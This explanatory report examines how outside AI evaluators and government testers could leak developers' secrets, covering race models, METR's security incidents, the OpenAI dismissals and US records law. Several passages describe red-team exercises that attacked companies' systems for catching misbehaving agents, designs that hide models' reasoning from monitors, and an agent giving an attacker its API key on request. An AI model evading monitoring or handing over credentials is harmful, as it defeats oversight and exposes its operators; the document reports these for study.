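Suppose that *e* and µ are still 1, and that B secretly learns A's capability while A carries on as before. If A's capability is 0.9 and B's is 0.7, B knows that A will score 0.45. B cuts its safety from 0.35 to just under 0.25 and wins a race it would have lost, which raises the chance of disaster from 55 to 75 per cent. If the capabilities are swapped, B learns that it can raise its safety from 0.45 to almost 0.55 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls from 55 to 45 per cent.

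Averaged over all possible capabilities, the leak halves A's chance of winning, from 50 to 25 per cent, while the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 67 to 62.5 per cent. With µ = 10, A's chance of winning drops only to 41 per cent, but the chance of disaster rises from 1.3 to 5.3 per cent. The leak therefore hurts A in both cases, but it can raise or lower the chance of disaster. This calculation assumes that A doesn't suspect a leak. If it does, it has a reason to cut its own precautions too.

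The leak may also be false. Suppose A's capability is really 0.5, but a rumour puts it at 0.9. B, with a capability of 0.7, would have won with a safety level of 0.35. Believing the rumour, B lowers its safety level to 0.25, which raises the chance of disaster from 65 to 75 per cent even though it would have won anyway. The Americans made this kind of mistake about Soviet missiles. An evaluator's information is likely to be better than a rumour, but it can still describe an earlier checkpoint or one narrow test. Neither model covers vague or partial information, though Armstrong and colleagues listed it as a possible refinement.

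A leaked test result is news for only a few weeks, until the model comes out. Unfortunately, a competitor decides how much to test its own next model during those same weeks.

A leak of training methods changes both what competitors know and how capable they are, and its effects last longer. In the example where both teams know everything and A has 0.9, a leak that lifts B from 0.1 to 0.7 raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 80 per cent. If the methods spread widely enough to turn a race between two teams into one between five, with µ and *e* still at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a model of when states deploy risky technology, a moderately hostile country that is behind holds back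 from using the technology unless it catches up with the leader. But catching up isn't always dangerous. Stafford and his co-authors also found, as Emery-Xu and colleagues report, that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

### The case for letting competitors know

What a competitor knows can change how fast it races, but it could also help companies agree to stop racing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter on slowing down, which called for tools to verify that a slowdown was happening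 (Fortune, 2026). Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed it, said that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine when such a slowdown could hold without government enforcement. In their model, two firms keep advancing until they choose to stop for good, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how advanced the leading firm is. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If they find out slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind and still be exposed to the risk its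 rival creates until the rival learned that it had stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows firms to slow down and speed up again, and it separates private from public harm neatly. Before any disaster, firm *i* earns

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. A rival's progress cuts its profit at the rate β. The risk of disaster, however, depends only on how far the more capable firm has got ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. If a leak helps the weaker firm catch up part of the way, the leader earns less at once, but the danger at that moment is the same.

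The problem is models that firms keep private. Suppose each firm sees its rival's model only after a delay *L*, and safety research advances at a fraction *g* of the top speed of development. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone notices. With a four-month delay and safety research advancing at half the top speed, the lead is two months of progress at top speed. Whatever the delay, no agreement to go slowly can last if the risk is low, but one can if the risk is high enough. In between, an agreement can last only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking what a company has built internally.

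That is an argument for showing rivals information that developers now treat as a leak. But racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is, so knowing a competitor's capabilities makes restraint possible but does not ensure it. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news can even do harm when firms only partly trust each other, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

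It is also an argument for regular, believable disclosure in both directions, which a leak doesn't provide. In the strategy that keeps both firms slow, each starts racing as soon as its rival appears to break the agreement. One false story about a hidden model could therefore end a slowdown that both were keeping to. A company that hears a true story about its rival still has no way to show its own caution.

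A slowdown also doesn't require sharing everything. To check on a rival, a firm needs to know how capable the rival's best internal model is, but not how the rival trained it. Toner drew a similar distinction in her testimony, though it may be hard to maintain in practice. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten security. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how to verify AI restraint, leaves this risk out of its calculations.

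A leader may sometimes have reason to share methods too, but as part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the leader gives the laggard some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. A laggard that already has those discoveries from a leak has less reason to agree to such a pact.

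## Who could pass it on, and has anyone done so?

A developer's secrets can reach a rival through an evaluator without anyone intending it. An evaluator's employee might change jobs, or the evaluator might test two rivals' models in the same month, sell its business or lose files to a hacker. A developer's own employee might tell an evaluator more than the company had agreed to share. Several leaks and near misses have become public since 2024. None of them shows an evaluator passing one developer's secrets to another, but they are too few and too poorly documented to say how often that happens.

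### Evaluators who change jobs or serve several developers

Toner's point that researchers take training methods with them when they change employers applies to evaluators too. An evaluator who joins a rival may keep every promise and still help it. Suppose they watched a developer spend three months on a way of generating training examples and then give up on it. If a colleague at the new company proposes the same method, they need only say they doubt it will work. They wouldn't have copied a file or described a secret, and the first developer would probably never find out.

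Few people know how to test the most capable models, so the same people turn up in several places. Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, when METR contracted him to help read the logs of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that METR has since hired him. He had therefore studied records from inside OpenAI before he joined METR, which has six staff in Anthropic's offices. This is not improper, and it is how people in a small field become experts.

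Evaluators can also learn about several rivals without changing jobs. When METR tested four developers' internal models in the spring of 2026, it also received nonpublic information, such as how the companies used those models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Work for different developers can overlap closely. METR's *Updates* lists a review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report on 20 October, the results of an exercise at OpenAI two days later, and another review for Anthropic on 5 November.

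In the OpenAI exercise, one employee of METR and one of Redwood spent three weeks attacking the systems that OpenAI uses to catch its agents misbehaving. In March, METR had published the results of a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic. Both exercises turned up new vulnerabilities. Someone who has beaten one company's monitoring has a good idea of where to look for weaknesses in another's. That knowledge is a large part of what makes an experienced evaluator useful, but it is also the tacit knowledge that Charnock and colleagues worried about. If an evaluator tells OpenAI about a gap that Anthropic has already closed, OpenAI benefits from Anthropic's work.

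Whether that matters depends on what the evaluator passes on. If better monitoring spreads from one company to another, the public gains and the first company loses little. A training method is different, because the first company may have spent a lot of money finding it. One proposal would limit an evaluator to one developer at a time, which would stop both kinds of transfer. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by third parties unlikely, but that is their judgement, not a measured rate.

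Information can also leak by accident. METR warns its staff about calendar entries that appear on displays outside meeting rooms, poor soundproofing, and forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. Staff must also avoid confirming that METR does not have access to a model. If they said "no" whenever that was true and otherwise declined to comment, people could infer that "no comment" meant yes. METR also asks staff not to say, outside official communications, that no company has anything close to a certain ability. If an evaluator who had tested four developers' internal models said this, a fifth developer could learn that none of the four was close.

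METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, which suggests there have been some. METR doesn't say how many in its public description of the log.

### An evaluator that a rival buys or funds

A company could also gain an evaluator's knowledge by buying the evaluator. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, the interpretability company that now works inside it, according to a report by The Information, which IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* summarises in Chinese. OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while investigating safety incidents involving its own models. Sam Altman took part in the discussions, and a senior executive suggested a price of more than $5 billion, or some other commercial arrangement. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February. There was no deal because Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long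 run as an independent company selling its technology to several AI developers.

The price and the reasons come from unnamed sources in The Information, so they are less certain than the partnership that OpenAI and Goodfire announced in November. If the sale had gone through, OpenAI would have employed the researchers who had studied the models of any rival that had let Goodfire look inside them. Confidentiality agreements normally survive a sale, so OpenAI could not simply have opened Goodfire's files on other customers, but the researchers would still have remembered what was in them. Even failed talks can reveal information, since a buyer usually asks about a company's customers and contracts before agreeing on a price.

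Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another startup. Unless Anthropic has sold its shares, it owns a tiny part of a company whose staff have deep access to OpenAI's internal models, though there is no report that Anthropic learns anything through the investment. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the companies they evaluate. Such a rule protects the evaluator's judgement, but the risk of a leak comes mainly from a developer owning shares in an evaluator that tests another developer.

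An evaluator's ownership can change while a developer is still negotiating with it, as may happen with Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Six weeks later, Anthropic said it was in early discussions with several organisations, including Hugging Face, about evaluating its models. Paul Lilly (2026) pointed out in *It's Official* that the purchase still needed regulatory approval. The discussions with Anthropic may also come to nothing.

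Nvidia publishes some models of its own but mainly sells chips to AI developers, so it might care less about how Claude works than about how much computing power Anthropic uses and for what. Knowing this would help it set prices and predict orders. In its post on evaluators, Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. Nvidia also supplies many of Anthropic's competitors. Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and would not require customers to use Nvidia chips. Those promises protect the platform's users, but a developer that let Hugging Face test its unreleased models would need separate promises about its secrets.

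Hugging Face's history suggests that a developer can't count on an evaluator to stay independent. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, and he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia a year before the sale. A developer that chose Hugging Face for its independence then would have had to reconsider within a year.

OpenAI was also in talks to buy a security auditor, Trail of Bits, according to another report by The Information, relayed in Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*. Trail of Bits had worked with OpenAI on a security programme and had made plug-ins for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Making those plug-ins doesn't require access to Anthropic's secrets, but a firm that audits several companies learns each one's weaknesses.

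### A break-in at the evaluator

A developer can guard its own network and still lose information through an attack on an evaluator's computers. METR has published the most detailed account of such attacks. It sorts its data into four categories, of which the two least sensitive are published results and unpublished work on publicly available models. The third covers results and transcripts from private models, hidden chains of thought, and access keys. The fourth covers architectures, training processes, release dates and incidents inside companies, which is much of what a rival would most like to know.

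METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in August 2026. In the first, in March, a METR researcher who had no access to the two sensitive categories was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher meant to put the control page online behind a Google login. But the software, much of it written by AI, had a flaw that silently switched the login off, leaving the page open to anyone for several days.

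METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching lists of newly registered websites for words connected with AI. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, which gave access to a developer's models, and the agent provided it. The attacker also set up a way to get back into the server later. Over three weeks, they used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

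METR gave several reasons for not noticing sooner:

- Its evaluations often use huge numbers of tokens, and its staff were used to seeing strange error messages during large tests.
- Its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that had failed because METR had reached its usage limit.
- Nobody was paying for the credits, so there was no bill to alarm anyone, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on that key.

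The key only worked for public models, so a competitor would have learned nothing from it that a paying customer couldn't.

The second incident came closer to exposing secrets. In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff phishing messages to get their logins.

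At about the same time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query one of its databases through the website where it publishes transcripts. The queries were supposed to return only public data, but a bug also allowed access to unpublished results. These were supposed to come only from non-sensitive models, but the database mistakenly included some material from the third category. METR shut down nearly all its public services after the warning, then turned this one back on a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported it, and METR paid the researcher a reward.

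The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. It believes nobody took any data from the two sensitive categories in either incident. To reach the sensitive transcripts, an attacker would have had to find the bug, work out how to use it, and identify and download the right files without causing a single error message, which METR considers highly unlikely.

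This is METR's own account. Calif, its security consultant, confirmed METR's findings on the March incident and made its own assessment of the damage, but METR has not published a separate report by Calif. METR also showed the post to several of the AI companies it works with before publication and made minor changes to the wording. Still, the account is probably honest, because an organisation that wanted to protect its reputation would hardly have volunteered that it put a faulty service back online.

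The way METR discovered these incidents is more worrying than what it lost. It noticed the March theft because the thief ran up a $600,000 computing bill, which a spy who wanted transcripts would have had no reason to do. In May, METR learned about the hackers from a tip and about the bug from a stranger.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The most public leak inquiry so far involved contact between OpenAI's own staff and Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had worked with METR. It followed a dispute over how OpenAI and its rivals should design their models.

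In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper arguing that AI companies should preserve the ability to read a model's chain of thought. Its co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

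By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, according to Hindustan Times. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

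On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's new model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" and said publicly that he was worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* described the change as letting a model think for longer before it writes each token of its chain of thought. This description doesn't explain how to build or train such a model, but it does suggest to competitors that the idea is worth trying.

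Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. In September, its security team called in several people, including the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The security officers saw that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages for those chats. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

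The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak and Balesni posted their versions online on 8 October (The Indian Express, 2026), and Wang described hers in another post.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
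| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

OpenAI's public explanations have been much less specific. Its first statement, quoted by Georgia Bell in *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'*, did not name the three researchers and said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. OpenAI replied the next day, in a statement that Financial Express printed in full, that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond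 what's outlined in the letter". It denied firing them for raising safety concerns. It also said it generally keeps employment matters private, and Associated Press (2026) noted that it did not give more specific reasons.

An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. Wang says the access was the only reason OpenAI gave her, so it remains unclear what she is supposed to have done wrong. OpenAI may have objected to something she did afterwards, though she says she shared the contents with no one.

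Korbak defended disappearing messages as a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They protect a conversation if someone steals a phone, but neither side can now use the deleted messages to prove its case.

Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to The Information. He told the Wall Street Journal that he never shares such information with reporters. Redwood and METR both said they take confidentiality seriously. The three researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

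As of late 2026, nobody has publicly shown who gave The Information its story, that any of the three told Greenblatt something he wasn't allowed to know, or that Greenblatt passed information to a journalist. OpenAI hasn't published any messages or identified the secret that the three supposedly mishandled, though it may have evidence that it can't release for legal reasons. The researchers haven't proved their own explanation either. Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him for warning about the loss of monitoring, and Balesni believes that it put company interests before safety. But an employer can have an unrelated, legitimate reason to fire a critic.

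Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, while those at OpenAI had not commented. The outsiders' belief is a judgement about OpenAI's reputation and doesn't show what happened on the phones.

If someone did leak Astra's design, they leaked it to the press, not privately to a rival. That makes it less like espionage, but every competitor could read the article the same day, and Pachocki's fear of a race was about what competitors would do next. The people trying hardest to stop companies from adopting less readable designs would have had little reason to advertise that one worked, unless they hoped publicity would create pressure against it. They could plausibly have wanted to keep it quiet or to publicize it, so guessing at motives doesn't identify the source.

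The dismissals also affected evaluators. Korbak said former colleagues had told the three that they were now afraid to talk to outsiders. The letter asked OpenAI to clarify how its employees may work with external safety organisations. Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI kept a formal relationship with METR, signing a new agreement in November. But even with a contract, evaluators depend on what employees are willing to say, and employees who are unsure what they may share will probably say less.

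### Leaks through developers' own staff and contractors

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* that it was unclear what information the company meant. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal.

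In both years OpenAI alleged a leak after an internal investigation, and the public could not check the claim. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action he was fired for, but Aschenbrenner believes the real reason was his warning to the board about security. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's explanation made the company look worse, which might be why it said so little in 2026. If he is right, companies have learned to say less about suspected leaks, and outsiders will find it even harder to learn from those leaks.

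Someone may also have tried to eavesdrop on OpenAI. The company found a recording device in one of its conference rooms in 2026, and the FBI arrested an engineer accused of planting it, according to Protos. The arrest came a few weeks before the news of the three dismissals. If the accusation is true, the device could have picked up conversations of a kind that outside evaluators rarely hear.

Contractors often have access to a developer's systems without being evaluators or employees. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because it was so good at hacking. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group in a private online forum got into the model the same day and had kept using it since, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration.

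The group got in by combining two leaks. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access, but the group had to guess where the model was. Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, explained that the guess relied on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which another group of hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. Information that may seem harmless, about how a company usually arranges its systems, thus helped the group find a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell.

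Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", so the strongest evidence for the break-in is the demonstration that Bloomberg saw. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had reached its core systems or gone beyond that contractor's environment. The group could use the model, but there is no sign that it learned how Anthropic had built it. A competitor with the same access could have measured the model's abilities and collected its answers for distillation.

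An evaluator with black-box access could do the same things, and in both cases the model stays on servers that the developer or its supplier controls. But an evaluator is normally one of a few named people with a contract for a particular job, while a contractor may have a large workforce, and the developer may not know everyone in it. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to a limited group of testers, but outsiders got in on the first day.

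### What the record can show about frequency

The known cases mostly began with developers' employees, contractors or hackers. There are far fewer evaluators than employees, so this doesn't show that evaluators are safer. Wang, quoted by thezvi, estimated that the 1,386 people who signed a petition on slowing AI development were about 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading AI companies, which would put the total at roughly 14,000 to 17,000. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six at OpenAI.

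If each of those 12 embedded evaluators were as likely to leak as an ordinary employee, there would be more than 1,000 leaks by employees for every leak by one of them. The real ratio would be lower, because many employees never see anything secret and many other evaluators work from outside. Even so, a handful of leaks by staff and none by evaluators is what we would expect if the two groups were equally careful.

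The absence of known leaks by evaluators doesn't show that the rate is low, either. Suppose outsiders have tested unreleased models 40 times and no leak has ever become public. Let *p* be the chance that a test leads to a leak, and *d* the chance that a leak becomes public. If the tests are independent of each other, the chance of a clean public record is:

P(no public leak) = (1 − p × d)^40

The table shows the largest *p* that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. Any higher rate would make the clean record surprising.

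| Share of leaks that become public | Highest leak rate per test that fits a clean record |
|---|---|
| All | 7% |
| Half | 14% |
| One in four | 29% |
| One in ten | 72% |
| One in twenty | 100% |

If the public hears about only one leak in ten, evaluators could leak after most tests and the record might still look clean. We can't tell whether they do, because any estimate of the leak rate depends almost entirely on *d*, the share of leaks that become public, and nobody knows *d*.

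There are good reasons to think few leaks become public. Someone who repeats a training trick in conversation leaves no log for a security team to find. If a rival later starts using the same trick, it may have had the idea independently, as competing laboratories often do. An evaluator that admits a leak may lose its access, and a developer that admits one may worry its investors or weaken its claim to a trade secret.

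AI companies also have a reason to disclose leaks by evaluators. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. A proven leak would have strongly supported their case, but neither company is known to have cited one. This is mild evidence that they haven't caught many evaluators leaking, though there may be leaks they didn't notice.

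Past tests are also a poor guide to the new arrangements, because embedded evaluators know much more that would be worth leaking. Their first placements began only in the autumn of 2026, and any leak from them could take months or years to become known.

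## Why do developers worry about government testers in particular?

A developer can stop working with a private evaluator it no longer trusts, but it is harder to turn away a government that may regulate the company, buy its products and control its exports. Government bodies must also answer requests from the public for documents, which private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research don't have to do. Bank examiners and drug reviewers raise some of the same worries, but AI developers are new to government testing and have had little time to learn how well officials keep their secrets.

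Developers fear that an official may have ties to a rival, that a member of the public may request the test records, that another agency may use them, or that the records may reach another state. The relevant laws and evidence differ for each concern.

### What governments receive

CAISI can test the models of five developers before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. According to NIST, its agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from across government may take part, and experts from several agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST says the agreements help the government understand what AI can do and the state of international competition in AI. Officials who don't test the models will therefore also hear about the results.

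Classified testing makes it harder for a rival to steal the results, but Hickok (2026) pointed out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a model's own developers might not learn how it scored if they lack a security clearance.

President Trump widened the government's access on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required officials to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any "trusted partner"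 gets it. Trusted partners are organisations, chosen jointly by the developer and the government, that receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, although press reports have usually described them as a wait before public release. The public may have to wait longer. If the partners then spend three weeks with the model, government testers will have known about it for more than seven weeks by the time ordinary customers can use it.

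The length of the review period was in dispute. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials had pushed for 14. A 90-day review could have lasted longer than the typical lead on Epoch AI's index.

The order requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, along with precautions against insiders and limits on use and disclosure, but it leaves the details to the framework. Under a clause standard in executive orders, it gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its own agreement with the government or on other laws.

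The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA covered models along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported. The executive order doesn't ask for training information. The bill's review would last 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more.

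### Inside the unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through it in a meeting with invited companies. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about the meeting and spoke to journalists anonymously.

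Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the fullest account of the framework. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would review the models, which would be kept in high-security storage during the review, with detailed logs of who used them. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

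These measures protect files better than they protect what testers remember. The reports don't specify whether the weights would move to government computers or stay with the developer under stricter controls. Moving them would create a second copy to protect, which testing through an API would avoid.

Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to the models during the review, without saying whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, cautiously took this to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, there would be fewer suspects after a leak, but the developer might be unable to use its best model for its own research for a month. If Axios meant government employees, the rule is an ordinary one that limits access to people who need it.

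Submitting a nearly finished model gives officials less time to leak news of it. But the framework excludes open models, and Axios's sources expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. An open-model developer with a nearly finished model could therefore hear a rival's release date and launch first, without waiting for a review.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) holds confidential customer lists, which the government uses to identify trusted partners, according to a government index described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). A competitor that saw such a list could call the customers on it, even if it knew nothing about the model.

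### Officials with ties to a rival

The clearest public case at CAISI itself is Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who became its director in April 2026 and held the job for four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cited a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job.

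In that account, the officials objected to Burns's connection with a company they were fighting, but nobody accused him of leaking anything. Still, the case suggests that governments draw on the same small pool of experts as private evaluators. Burns could give up his shares, but he would still know what he had learned at two competing companies.

A US conflict-of-interest law, Section 208 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take a substantial part in an official matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, or a company with which they are negotiating a job. Agencies can grant waivers, and the law does not cover the president or vice president. Under a separate ethics rule, officials generally should stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency lets them take part.

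These rules mainly protect the fairness of decisions, so they are poorly suited to preventing leaks. A CAISI tester who owned shares in OpenAI would have to stay away from tests of OpenAI's models. The tester would have to avoid Anthropic's models only if testing them had a direct and predictable effect on OpenAI's value, which is harder to show. Likewise, a tester who left OpenAI last month should normally avoid OpenAI's models but might be free to examine Anthropic's, which is the assignment that would worry Anthropic more.

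The rules are even weaker after an official leaves. Federal law restricts former officials from lobbying the government on matters they handled, but it doesn't generally stop a former tester from taking a technical job at a rival developer. Government ethics rules forbid employees to use non-public information for private gain, but it is hard to tell when someone uses what they remember, as it is with private evaluators.

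Staff have been leaving CAISI (now CAISSI), and some may well end up at the companies whose rivals they tested, since developers pay far more than the government does. *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, N+'s Spanish version of an Associated Press report, doesn't say where they went. It puts the centre's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

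### Requests for public records

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The agency can withhold only records that fall under one of the law's exemptions. According to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), it must also expect that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids release. It must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. In court, it normally has to list what it is withholding and why, in a document called a Vaughn index after a 1973 case.

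Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act is the main protection companies have against disclosure. It covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from outside sources. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Many courts had previously also required evidence that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

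A developer's training method should pass this test easily, because the company keeps it private and any sensible testing agreement would include a promise of confidentiality. A customer list would probably pass too. A release date would pass until the release made it public.

Legal protection for test results is less certain. If CAISI measures a model's hacking ability itself, the government has produced the score rather than obtaining it from the developer. Courts have generally refused to apply Exemption 4 to information the government generates, though they may protect a company's facts when an agency repeats them in its own report. To withhold its own scores, the government would have to argue that they were classified, part of internal deliberations, or protected by another law. Exemption 4 may therefore not cover how capable an unreleased model is, which is one of the things a rival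 would most like to know.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets or confidential business information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose the job. Courts have read the act to cover at least everything that Exemption 4 covers, so an agency usually can't choose to release information that the exemption lets it withhold. If an agency does plan to release a company's confidential information, it must normally warn the company first, and the company can sue to stop the release.

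The act's wording covers officers and employees of the government, so it is doubtful whether it applies to someone who has left. The Supreme Court also held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the act gives a company no right to sue the person who leaked. To sue, the company would need a different law, such as the one on theft of trade secrets, and evidence of who leaked what.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

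Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarianism in government, brought the first big test of public-records law on AI testing. It asked four agencies for the framework and related records on 7 August 2026 and sued them on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), it sought the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the rules for granting access to models, and stated that it wasn't seeking classified information, such as the hacking benchmark.

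In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) gave the group's reasons for suing. He argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. He also noted that the administration had retaliated against AI companies before.

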